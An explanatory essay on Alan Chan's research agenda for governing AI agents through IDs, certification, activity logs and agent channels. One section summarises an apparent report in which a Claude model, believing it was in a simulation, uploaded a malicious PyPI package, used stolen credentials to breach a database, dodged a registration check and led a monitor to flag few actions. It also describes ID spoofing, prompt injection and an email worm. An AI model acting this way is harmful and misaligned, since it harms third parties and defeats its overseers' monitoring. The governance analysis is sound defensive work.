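# Agent infrastructure: Alan Chan's research agenda for governing AI agents

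## What agent infrastructure is and why Alan Chan argues for it

AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out actions in open-ended environments, such as comparing products on the web and then buying one. Agent infrastructure consists of technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape how agents deal with people, services and each other. Examples would include an ID that an agent presents to a website and a mechanism that lets a bank reverse an agent's mistaken payment. Alan Chan and his co-authors proposed the concept. He is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. According to his GovAI staff profile, he works on governing AI agents and has a PhD from Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

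Chan's work falls within technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), which Chan co-wrote, defines this field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". AI governance here means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Unlike AI safety and alignment research, technical AI governance does not aim directly at making AI systems safer. For example, a method that lets an outside auditor evaluate a model reliably does not change the model, but it gives a regulator a way to enforce a safety rule. The paper also cautions that solving all the technical problems, including those discussed below, would not solve AI governance, because many of the hard questions are political or moral.

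### Agents and the parties around them

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the agenda, defines an agent as a machine-learning model together with whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent can act on a flight-booking site itself. It can also work from a loose request, whereas a conventional program, such as a sorting algorithm, needs exact instructions. Agents built on language models usually act by sending commands to tools, meaning other pieces of software. An agent's environment consists of those tools and its counterparties: the people, organisations, services and other agents it deals with.

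One model can run as many agents at once, so some of the proposed infrastructure applies to an agent instance, which is a single running copy with its own user, interaction history, memory and tools. Operating systems similarly give each running program its own process number. Distinguishing between instances matters because copies of the same model can behave differently. If an attacker hijacks the instance booking one customer's holiday, the booking site has good reason to block that instance but much less reason to block every other customer's.

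A deployer usually operates between the user and the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines a deployer as an organisation that runs AI systems for users. OpenAI deploys models it developed itself, but a deployer can also serve customers another company's model. Some people run agents on their own or rented hardware, so an investigator has no deployer to turn to in those cases.

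### What counts as infrastructure

Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that are designed to mediate and influence agents' interactions with their environments and their impacts on those environments. They contrast it with system-level interventions, which change the AI system itself, for instance by fine-tuning it, rewriting its prompt, or filtering its training data. In their analogy to road safety, system-level interventions resemble driver training, while agent infrastructure resembles traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which help to some extent whoever is driving. They present the two approaches as complementary in many cases.

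The definition excludes memory systems and cloud computing, which agents need simply to run. It also excludes laws, regulatory action and civic initiatives, as well as particular protective uses of AI, such as a company using an agent to find weaknesses in its own security. Chan and his co-authors do expect infrastructure to help with some of these. For example, a court could more easily apply contract law to a deal between two agents if it had reliable evidence of whose agents they were. That evidence would not settle who should pay when the deal goes wrong, and they call infrastructure a platform for policies and norms rather than a complete solution. They also set aside diffuse effects such as mass unemployment.

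Within those limits, they name three functions. Attribution means tying actions, properties and other information to particular agents, their users or other actors. Interaction means shaping how agents deal with counterparties. Response means detecting and remedying harmful actions.

Their worked example is a company whose agents do much of what employees do now. For attribution, each agent has at least one human who answers for its actions, and customers or a mediator can find out who that is. For interaction, the agents use a common protocol to coordinate with other firms' agents and make commitments those firms can rely on, while human managers can step in when an agent malfunctions. For response, the company can undo an agent's botched update to somebody's pay. Some of this infrastructure could stay inside one organisation, much as Slack does for human staff. Adoption is harder when unrelated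 organisations all have to use the same system before it is much use to any of them.

The agenda began with gathering information about agents and expanded in stages to shaping what they do. *Visibility into AI Agents*, published in January 2024 by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), addressed a shortage of "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. It assessed three ways to get that information: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In a GovAI summary with the same title, Chan explained that agents work under limited supervision by design, so users may not notice misbehaviour and third parties may not know that they are dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues called for further study before anyone put the measures into practice. The June 2024 paper on IDs proposed a possible design for identifiers and recommended limited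 experiments, during which services would still admit agents that had no ID. The January 2025 paper, published that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, kept identification and added ways to shape what agents do and to repair the damage afterwards.

### The argument

Chan makes the case most briefly in *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a five-minute talk to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended. He gave it at an event on 23 April 2025, which FAR.AI Staff (2025) describe in *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*. Chan said that alignment was important and necessary, but that he did not expect it to be enough.

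Chan starts from the claim that agents may misbehave once companies deploy them, and he gives two reasons, either of which would be enough. A training technique that produces good behaviour in the situations a developer foresaw may fail in new ones, especially when an agent works for a long time among many different counterparties. Competition may also weaken safeguards, because a company that wants to push capabilities forward may release a system before it is safe enough.

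An agent running a scam has to act on the internet, contact the victim and arrange to receive money or bank details. A chatbot affects the world through its user, but an agent must take these steps itself. Chan argues that changing the agent's environment can therefore limit the harm it does. If every actor refused to deal with the scamming agent, it would have no effect on the world.

That conclusion is true as stated, but it is far from a working safeguard. Scam victims have not refused to deal with the scammer, so for refusal to protect them, they need some way to recognise a bad agent, or a bank, platform or phone network has to recognise it for them and be willing to turn it away. Chan's example of a remedy is an ID showing that a real person authorised the agent, but he told the workshop that how to enforce such a requirement was an important open question. The argument also barely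 covers harms that an agent does to its own user through bad advice, where it behaves much like a chatbot.

Chan wants infrastructure to provide additional layers of protection in case work on the agent itself fails. In *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, a November 2024 episode of the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked him why measures outside the agent should appeal to more people than measures on the agent itself. Chan replied that he was not claiming they were more robust. He described a "Swiss cheese-type model", in which the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. He again used roads as an example. Drivers cannot always act safely, so some places build roundabouts, which are safer than ordinary intersections.

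Filan pressed the road analogy by distinguishing lane markings, which help drivers see the situation, from speed bumps, which physically restrain them, and licence plates, which let police trace them. Chan thought the equivalent of licence plates would work even on bad agents, because other agents could refuse to deal with them. The equivalent of lane markings, such as showing an agent the relevant law before each transaction, would help only if the agent was already law-abiding or at least responsive to incentives. For speed bumps, he suggested rate limits, which websites already use against floods of traffic. The backup argument is therefore much weaker for measures that depend on an agent's goodwill, since the backup is needed when that goodwill is missing.

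A separate argument for agent infrastructure applies even when agents behave well. Even if alignment worked perfectly, and a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent each did exactly what its user wanted, the buyer's agent could not tell whether the other agent really acted for the supplier. Neither could hold the other to a price without some mechanism that made the promise binding. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that changing agents' behaviour one system at a time does not fully settle how different agents will interact with each other and with everyone else. Shared protocols would let agents communicate and reach agreements efficiently, and linking an agent to a legally responsible person would give strangers a reason to trust it. They compare such infrastructure to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections, which made safe online payment possible and so enabled trillions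 of dollars in trade.

I find this second argument harder to dispute than the argument from misbehaviour, but it also covers less of what worries Chan.

 

Companies will want shared rules that make agents more useful, whether or not agents misbehave. In a later GovAI post, *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private firms to have strong incentives to build tools that help users control agents and help agents transact, but weaker incentives to manage risks that spread across the economy. The case for infrastructure to manage those risks still rests on the possibility that agents misbehave.

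### The argument and the 2026 incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a September 2026 report by Anthropic, examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The cases allow a rough check on Chan's premises that deployed agents may misbehave and that they do harm by acting on their surroundings. This reading is an inference, since Anthropic wrote the report to explain its own models' conduct.

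In all four cases, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic then reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

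This looks much like the failure of generalisation that Chan had in mind. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in one when unsure. That assumption was correct in training but wrong on the open internet, and Anthropic had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its checks before release. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because Anthropic found no definitive root cause and the milder forms of the behaviour did not become more common as training went on.

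The evidence on competition is weaker. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries and one without them. It chose the version without them, which staff found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment. Anthropic now considers removing those exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It says it was balancing alignment against usability with imperfect information, and does not mention pressure from rivals. The episode shows a developer giving up some safety training for a product it expected users to prefer, which is milder than rushing out a system before it is safe.

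The harm depended on the agents' surroundings at every step, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. This supports Chan's general idea, although isolating a test is much easier than governing agents that need the open internet. The way the model gained access to PyPI is less encouraging. It needed an email address, but registering one required a phone number, which it tried and failed to find the money for. It then got around this obstacle with a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

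Safeguards outside the agent can also repeat its mistakes. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's references to a simulation made the activity look permissible. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Infrastructure that relies on an agent's account of itself would have the same weakness.

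Work on the agent itself is still worthwhile. In a simulated re-creation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks additional alignment training may explain part of the improvement. The original tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents can misbehave in conditions their developers did not foresee, but they are a poor guide to how often customers' agents misbehave.

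### Where Chan thinks the work can start

Chan thinks people can make progress on this, mostly for practical reasons. Much of the infrastructure need not be new. In his GovAI post, he suggests that ways to authorise an agent could extend the existing protocols through which people delegate access to web services, and that agent identification could extend existing communication protocols. The organisations that maintain internet standards could then help settle on common versions.

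He also looks for measures that people with very different views of AI could accept. He told Filan that he was highly uncertain about how fast capabilities would improve and whether they would level off. Someone who worries today about agents making spam calls and someone who worries about agents running cyberattacks or working alone in a biology laboratory both have reason to want to know which agent did what, and for whom.

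Chan would start with the measures that are relatively easy to introduce, especially those that could build on existing efforts or legislation. He gave IDs as an example. He saw a general consensus in favour of openness about where AI systems are in use, and he thought the EU's AI Act could provide an opening for some form of identification, because it requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. He also acknowledged that the measures that are easy to introduce might not be useful.

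He responded to that doubt by favouring infrastructure that people can make stricter or looser as evidence comes in. Someone who expects few problems from agents could accept a bare identifier with no information about the user. If agents turned out to misgeneralise all the time, evade their limits and pick up new tools, the same system could require an accountable user for each agent and a list of the tools it can access. Other parties could then be wary of an agent with suspiciously many tools.

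Filan asked for something that would fail this test, and Chan proposed a kill switch, a system through which some actor could unilaterally shut down the agent behind any given ID. Chan spoke of "a point of no return": once a government had forced companies to build the switch into their agents, it would be hard to get rid of, and the government might misuse it. This example complicates his case for the ID system he favours, because the kill switch would depend on one. A sceptic could accept the bare identifier on its merits but still object to it as a first step, and would fear the very possibility Chan offers as an assurance, that an ID scheme can always become stricter. Chan and colleagues also warn that widely adopted infrastructure can be difficult to reverse even when it proves harmful.

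These rules of thumb don't establish which infrastructure should come first. Chan told Filan that he was "pretty confused about" what to prioritise, and he and his co-authors take no explicit stance in the 2025 paper, though they offer some considerations. IDs and communication protocols are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for overseeing an agent or undoing its actions help even if few people adopt them. Chan and his co-authors note that this could lead a group with little money to favour infrastructure that does not need wide adoption, which would count against IDs, the easy win that Chan described to Filan. Devices for making binding commitments can wait until agents can negotiate complex agreements. Protocols for communication and commitment matter most for failures of cooperation between agents, while oversight and reversal matter most for misuse and misalignment.

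## How agents would be identified and certified

An agent's ID helps only if other parties recognise it and know what it refers to. In their 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues define an ID as a container for an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one agent instance. The attributes are any facts that could help someone decide how to deal with that instance. Chan and colleagues compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 but can also lead to information about other 747s.

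### What an agent ID contains

The identifier has the form system_identifier:instance_identifier. All instances of a system share the first part, and each instance has its own second part. Suppose a deployer called Northgate runs an assistant with the system identifier NG-assist-4. One customer's copy might be NG-assist-4:7f31 and another's NG-assist-4:b802, so a website could block one without blocking the other.

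Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that deployers attach a system card (a document describing a system and its test results) and a database of incidents that involved the system. Deployers would also attach the IDs of the instance's ancestors (the instances it came from) and descendants (the instances it created). Not everyone needs to see every attribute. For example, a regulator might be able to look up the user's identity while an online shop could not.

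Because users can copy, combine and retrain AI systems, the paper also proposes rules for when an ID should change:

| What the user does | What happens to the ID |
|---|---|
| Starts a new chat | The deployer creates a new instance identifier |
| Reloads a saved chat | The old ID stays, because the earlier history still bears on the agent's behaviour |
| Regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | Each branch gets its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor |
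| Combines several instances into one | The combination gets a new ID with links to its parts, which can go on running separately |
| Fine-tunes the system on new data | The system identifier changes, with a link to the original system's |

A deployer can apply these rules only to events it can see. If someone's own software combines the outputs of two Northgate agents, Northgate may never learn that a third agent exists. A user can also paste an old conversation into a new chat, and the new chat will look unrelated. Northgate could search its customers' inputs for similarities, but the authors consider that invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high.

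Giving each new chat a new instance identifier also lets a user escape an agent's bad record by starting another chat. The incident database for the whole system would remain, but it covers every customer and so reveals little about this one. An instance's record is much more informative if agents run for months and their users would lose something by starting again.

### Making an ID hard to fake

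Chan and colleagues consider three attacks, including tampering and ID spoofing. In tampering, someone alters an ID in transit, for instance by deleting a past incident. Most traffic from digital assistants already travels over encrypted connections, which protect against this. In ID spoofing, an attacker makes up an ID and claims that Northgate issued it. To guard against this, Northgate digitally signs its IDs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, perhaps after a trusted third party has confirmed that the key is Northgate's.

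Instance spoofing, in which an attacker copies a genuine ID and attaches it to a different agent, is harder to stop because the signature on the ID is still valid. One proposed defense is to bind the ID to the instance's outputs, as the C2PA standard binds claims about the origin of a photograph or text to the content itself. If Northgate signs the ID together with each message its agent sends, an attacker who has copied the ID still cannot sign a new message.

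An ID can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The recipient has to trust whoever wrote it, and even honest authors make mistakes. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card. An ID linking to that card would have been authentic but out of date.

Existing identifiers do part of this job. An API token is a key that a service gives to a customer's software, and an OAuth token lets software use someone's account without the password. A hotel site can revoke either kind of token, but the agent can keep using an airline's site that issued it a different one. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add that such tokens do not cover dealings between agents and cannot connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. IP addresses can change, and several people can share one. A watermark indicates that content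 came from an AI system but not which instance produced it. It could carry an ID, though a user might be able to remove the watermark.

### Following a scam call back to its user

The 2024 paper describes a case in which an agent runs a telephone scam. In a version with invented IDs, a Northgate customer tells NG-assist-4:7f31 to defraud people by phone. The agent uses a second fictional deployer, Calloway, to create three sub-agents, CW-voice-2:a01, CW-voice-2:a02 and CW-voice-2:a03, which make the calls. Each sub-agent's ID links to 7f31, and the telephone company stores the caller's ID with its record of each call.

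When a victim reports a call, the telephone company looks it up, finds the ID CW-voice-2:a02 and gives it to the police. The police go to Calloway, with a warrant if they need its logs, and follow the ancestor link from a02 to NG-assist-4:7f31. Northgate's records connect that instance to a customer account. The descendant links from 7f31 also lead to a01 and a03, so the police can look for other victims and Calloway can shut down the remaining callers.

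The weakest point is the link between the two companies. Calloway sees a new customer who wants three voice agents, and it learns about agent 7f31 only if 7f31 presents its ID and Calloway records it. The paper's assignment rules mostly concern what one deployer can observe on its own systems, and they don't explain how an ID would pass from one company to another. The scammer could also break the link manually by getting a script from Northgate and pasting it into three new chats at Calloway.

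Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer could choose a deployer that doesn't give its agents IDs, or run the agents on their own hardware. The telephone company could refuse service to agents without IDs, which raises the question of how anyone would make IDs compulsory. Companies also won't store every record forever, so some may be deleted before the police ask for them.

The authors claim only a modest benefit, even when every link holds. Police can already ask internet providers to trace IP addresses, so IDs might only save them time.

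### Linking an agent to a person

Tracing an agent leads only to a customer account, which could be in a false name. Identity binding addresses this problem. Chan and colleagues define it as authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions.

Banks already carry out the first step because the law requires them to verify their customers' identities. Many other services identify customers only by pseudonymous accounts. When the 2025 paper appeared, no comparable system existed for agents that deal directly with each other, or for other parties who might share responsibility, such as an insurer that covers an agent's mistakes.

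For the second step, an agent's messages could carry the user's name in their metadata, but people can remove metadata, and users may have good reasons not to show their names to every website. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest a trusted intermediary. A user might show her passport to the intermediary, which would store her name and give her agent a credential confirming that a real person is responsible for it. The telephone company would see the credential but not her name. If the agent then defrauded somebody, a court could order the intermediary to reveal her name, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask for a name and on what grounds, and how such a service would work for agents.

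This arrangement hides names from counterparties but stores them in one place, which would be an obvious target for thieves and governments. It would not stop a scammer with a stolen passport. It also identifies who is accountable for an agent, which may not be the person who caused the harm. For example, if an attacker takes over an agent through prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the agent reads), the credential still identifies the owner.

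### Certifying what an agent is like

A counterparty can know who is behind an agent without knowing whether the agent is safe to deal with. Certification would let the user, the deployer or an outside auditor make a claim about the agent that others can verify, and withdraw the claim if it stops being true. The claim might cover which tools the agent can access, how much autonomy it has, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation.

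A deployer can easily list the tools it has given an agent, but it is harder to establish that nobody has hijacked the agent. In an example from the 2024 paper, a trusted third party searches the agent's interaction history for prompt injections and adds a certificate to its ID if it finds none. This gives the third party access to everything the user has told the agent. The authors suggest running behavioural tests on the agent instead and attaching the results. They also think certificates should leave out claims that nobody knows how to establish, such as a guarantee that an agent will never violate a safety rule.

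The certificate also has to belong to the right instance. It can include the instance identifier, but the counterparty must still verify that it is dealing with that instance, so instance spoofing would defeat certificates too. Chan and colleagues list this verification as an open question, along with when to revoke a certificate. Some claims would go out of date quickly. If an agent opens a malicious web page five minutes after an auditor finds no prompt injection, the certificate is already misleading. Continuous checks would help, but they would expose even more of the user's history.

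Certifiers may also do the job badly. The 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, as a cautionary example. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested the seals using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave websites single-use email addresses, installed their downloads on virtual computers and recorded the resulting spam and spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 924 had a TRUSTe seal. SiteAdvisor's data marked 50 of these (5.4%) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

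A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if good sites are more likely to have it than bad ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman found that untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have a TRUSTe seal (0.38% compared with about 0.17%). He attributes this to adverse selection, because the least trustworthy sites have the most reason to want a seal that is easy to get.

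TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. This shows that TRUSTe made some effort, but it doesn't address the study's comparison. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and adware, whereas TRUSTe's seal covered privacy. Edelman accepts that the two standards differ but argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. People could similarly take a certificate that an agent deletes confidential data as proof that the agent is safe.

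TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal programme, examined applicants more closely, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That number is too small to show that the seal worked, and Edelman's estimates for it were not statistically significant. The programme had a backlog, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants. Certifying agent instances one at a time would be a far bigger task, so most of the checks would have to be automatic.

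Chan and colleagues propose oversight of certifiers and rules that make them disclose how they work. Edelman would also consider making certifiers liable for negligence.

### Privacy, tracking and false accusation

An identifier doesn't reveal a user's name by itself, but Chan and colleagues accept that it could still expose the user. The times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to work out who sent it. Websites could record an agent's ID and share their records, much as advertisers track people with cookies. A personal assistant that kept the same ID for a year would leave a detailed record of its user's tastes, and advertisers or political campaigns could try to influence the user through the assistant. Keeping an ID long enough to build a useful reputation therefore also makes tracking possible.

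The authors' main reply is to limit who sees which information. A deployer could hide some attributes or disclose only the relevant part, and could attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high. They concede that it would be difficult to stop a recipient from passing the information on. They also expect pressure to attach more information to IDs once these exist. Fraud-prevention data is an obvious candidate, and they warn that scoring users this way could unfairly shut some people out of services.

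Chan and colleagues also worry about false accusations. If an attacker's agent passes as someone else's, an innocent person may face an investigation without the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. They say that an ID should not be the sole or conclusive evidence, and that anyone who can see a compromised ID should be able to see that it is compromised. Better cryptography would not eliminate the risk, because a hijacked agent carries its owner's genuine ID.

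Because of these risks, the authors recommend only limited experiments, beginning where agents can have a large effect, such as moving significant sums of money or contacting people. A bank could let agents without IDs use its service, but less often. This is a sensible way to test whether IDs help honest users, but it would reveal less about scammers, who could accept the limit and stay anonymous.

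### What exists in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could be part of existing duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI, such as the one in Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act. That duty falls on providers whose systems interact directly with people, except where the use of AI is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

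The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2026 go a little further for agents. Agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, according to *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) by the law firm William Fry. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that an autonomous agent should state again whom it acts for at key steps, such as when it seeks authorisation.

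This is still far from an ID. A person learns that the caller is an AI system and hears a name, but gets no unique identifier, no proof that the name is right and no link to past incidents. The rule does not cover communication purely between machines, so it does not help a website's software or another company's agent. The notice must also be one that people can perceive, so a machine-readable mark alone is not enough. Someone could add an agent ID to the notice, but Article 50(1) does not require it.

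Engineers have made more progress on signatures. In May 2025, Meunier (2025) gave a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, two drafts on authenticating bots. A later version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), became a working-group document in September 2026 but is not yet a finished standard. The bot's operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests in a similar way.

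This makes it much harder to impersonate an operator. But the signature proves only which operator a bot belongs to (see the glossary entry *Web Bot Auth*). A website could confirm that a request came from Northgate without learning whether 7f31 or b802 sent it. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (May 2026), a related proposal, describes a card where an operator can state its agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. The card resembles a small set of attributes, but a signature on it would show who made the statements, not whether they are true.

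Other bodies are working on the link between agents and users. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) survey these efforts in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research. The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that an agent should prove both who it is and what its user has allowed it to do, rather than act as if it were the user. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre is examining how identification, authentication and authorisation can apply to agents. A Chinese standards committee is developing identifiers for agent instances as well as for the software packages they run from, which is closer to Chan's design than the IETF's signatures are.

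The companion report makes "traceable identity" one of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that expire and that agents cannot transfer. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, and Chan contributed to the Singapore project, so this is not an independent endorsement. Bengio and colleagues also report that many systems now create agents for a single task and delete them soon afterwards, which makes lasting credentials unworkable. Credentials that expire with the agent would solve that, but someone investigating a month later would depend on whatever records the deployer had kept.

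## How agents' actions would be logged, shaped and undone

An investigator who has traced an agent still has to find out what it did. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways of following an agent's activity. Real-time monitoring checks the agent's actions as they happen, so that the deployer or a service provider can step in. An activity log records selected inputs and outputs so that somebody can examine them later. Monitoring doesn't require a log. A messaging app, for example, can delete an abusive message as soon as a filter catches it, without keeping anyone's chats.

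The distinction matters to companies that don't want a supplier to hold their confidential data. By the time of the 2024 paper, some cloud providers already let certain customers use language models without logging, as long as automated abuse checks stayed on, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.

### What monitoring can catch and what needs a log

A monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules, such as a ban on a certain tool or a cap on spending. It could also pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. Some problems are visible only when several agents are compared. If ten sellers' agents are colluding, each one's prices may look normal, but a monitor that can tell the agents apart by their IDs might notice the prices moving together. That would be a reason to investigate but not proof of collusion,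 because a rise in wholesale costs would have the same effect.

Other harms appear too slowly for a monitor to catch. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens and interviews job applicants and decides whom to hire. A bias in its decisions might become visible only after years, or when somebody compares many companies. Logs may therefore have to outlast the agent, and an investigator may have to combine the logs of two agents if the second took over the first one's work.

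*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says a complete log covers all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including the user's request, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the request) and whatever the agent's tools send back. Chan and colleagues suggest considering separate logs for the agent's written reasoning and its use of memory. The reasoning can help an investigator, but it can also mislead an automated monitor, as Claude Mythos 5's references to a simulation did.

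*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, adds the identity the agent used for each tool call. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, the commands show what happened, and the identity helps show why the agent was able to do it. Someone may have carelessly given it an administrator's account, or it may have got around the access controls.

No single party sees everything an agent does. When an agent books a flight, for example, its deployer sees its whole exchange with the user but not what happens inside the airline's booking system, while the airline sees only the requests it receives. Chan and colleagues therefore expect both to keep logs. The airline also has its own reasons to keep them, because they help it spot abuse and improve its interface.

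A log can contain anything from a brief summary to a record of every action. More detail helps investigators, but it costs more to store, takes more expertise to analyse and reveals more about the user. As one compromise, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period if an investigation begins. Incident reports could then include redacted logs, and investigators could access fuller versions.

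Practice is less developed than the proposals. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but as of mid-2026 most tools for monitoring agents are still built into individual products. Standards for agent telemetry, the data that agents send out about their own operation, are only beginning to emerge. Without them, an investigator may have to match a deployer's log with an airline's by hand.

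### The surveillance objection

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if agents handle people's shopping, correspondence and job applications, a record of the agents' actions is close to a record of what those people do. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few deployers. A government that wanted to monitor its citizens could seek records from those companies.

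As with IDs, their main answer is to collect less data where the risk is low and to limit access to the rest, by granularity and by quantity. Granularity is how much detail someone can see: totals, individual records without names, or records that identify the user. Quantity is how many records they can see: all of them, those that match an approved search, or specific ones they request and give a compelling reason to see. A regulator studying bias in hiring agents might get totals for the whole market, while an investigator looking into one complaint might get only one named user's log. An independent adjudicator could approve requests like the investigator's.

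There is a precedent in finance. The US commodities regulator collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

These limits would help against an overly curious official, but thieves and governments would still want the stored logs, just as they would want stored names. Removing names may also do little to protect a user whose inbox the agent has read. Users would be safest if the deployer kept no logs or deleted them early, but then nobody could use the logs to investigate harms that take years to appear. Real-time monitoring doesn't avoid the objection. Even if the deployer stores nothing, its software reads everything, and a government could order it to flag political activity as well as fraud. Chan and colleagues don't claim to have settled these trade-offs. They also suggest that users or their representatives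 could control the data through a trust.

### Agent channels

A service provider may also need to contain an ongoing incident. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which would separate agents' traffic from other traffic to a digital service. Guest Wi-Fi similarly keeps visitors' devices off a household's main network.

A channel could be an API (an interface for software) that a website offers to agents, leaving its ordinary pages to people. It could also be a block of IP addresses reserved for agents, or separate routing systems that carry their traffic. A website can build an API by itself, but the other two options would need more cooperation from network operators.

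The clearest use of an agent channel is to stop a worm that spreads through text instructions. Suppose many people have assistants that read and answer their email. An attacker sends one assistant a message with a hidden instruction to forward it to everyone in the address book. The assistant obeys, the recipients' assistants do the same, and the worm spreads faster than people can read the messages. If the assistants reach the email service through an agent channel, the service can close that channel to stop the copying while people still log in and read their mail through the human one. A person who opens the message can ignore the strange request. The service can then delete the copies and reopen the agent channel.

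The measure fails if few agents use the channel. An assistant that logs in through the ordinary web page, as if it were its user, carries on forwarding the worm. A standard epidemic formula gives a rough idea of how many assistants have to be on the channel. If each infected assistant would normally infect R others, and a share c of all assistants use the channel, then after it closes each infected assistant still at large infects about

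R × (1 − c)

others. The outbreak shrinks only if this number is below 1. For a worm that normally spreads to three assistants, more than two thirds would have to be on the channel. For one that spreads to ten, it would take more than 90%. This assumes that assistants write to each other at random, which real ones would not, but it shows why partial adoption may not be enough.

The opposite error is less serious. If some ordinary software ends up on the agent channel, it simply has to follow the same rules.

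Chan and colleagues would attract agents to the agent channel by making it better than the human one, with simpler pages and looser limits on requests. They warned in 2025 that this might be urgent. Agents still struggled with websites made for people, which gave their developers a reason to want an alternative, but that reason would weaken as agents improved. It has probably weakened already, since Claude Mythos 5 got an email address and uploaded a package to PyPI during a test. A service could also restrict visitors that click faster than people do. This would amount to an agent channel without a special interface, though an agent could evade the check by slowing down.

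Channels could make attacks less likely. An attacker can change a web page in ways that people cannot see but an agent can read. An API gives attackers fewer places to hide content, although text sent through it can still contain a prompt injection.

### How agents talk to each other and to tools

Agent channels connect agents to existing services. Agents that deal with each other need rules for their messages, a way to find the right recipient and a way to deliver the messages. Chan and colleagues point out that ordinary communication services are often designed for human users. Opening a Gmail account, for example, requires access to a phone number.

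Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) is the leading protocol for communication between agents. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to contact it. Another agent reads the card, agrees on a message format with the first agent and hands it a task. The messages travel over HTTP, which web browsers also use. Before A2A, developers had to write new code for every pair of agents built on different frameworks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

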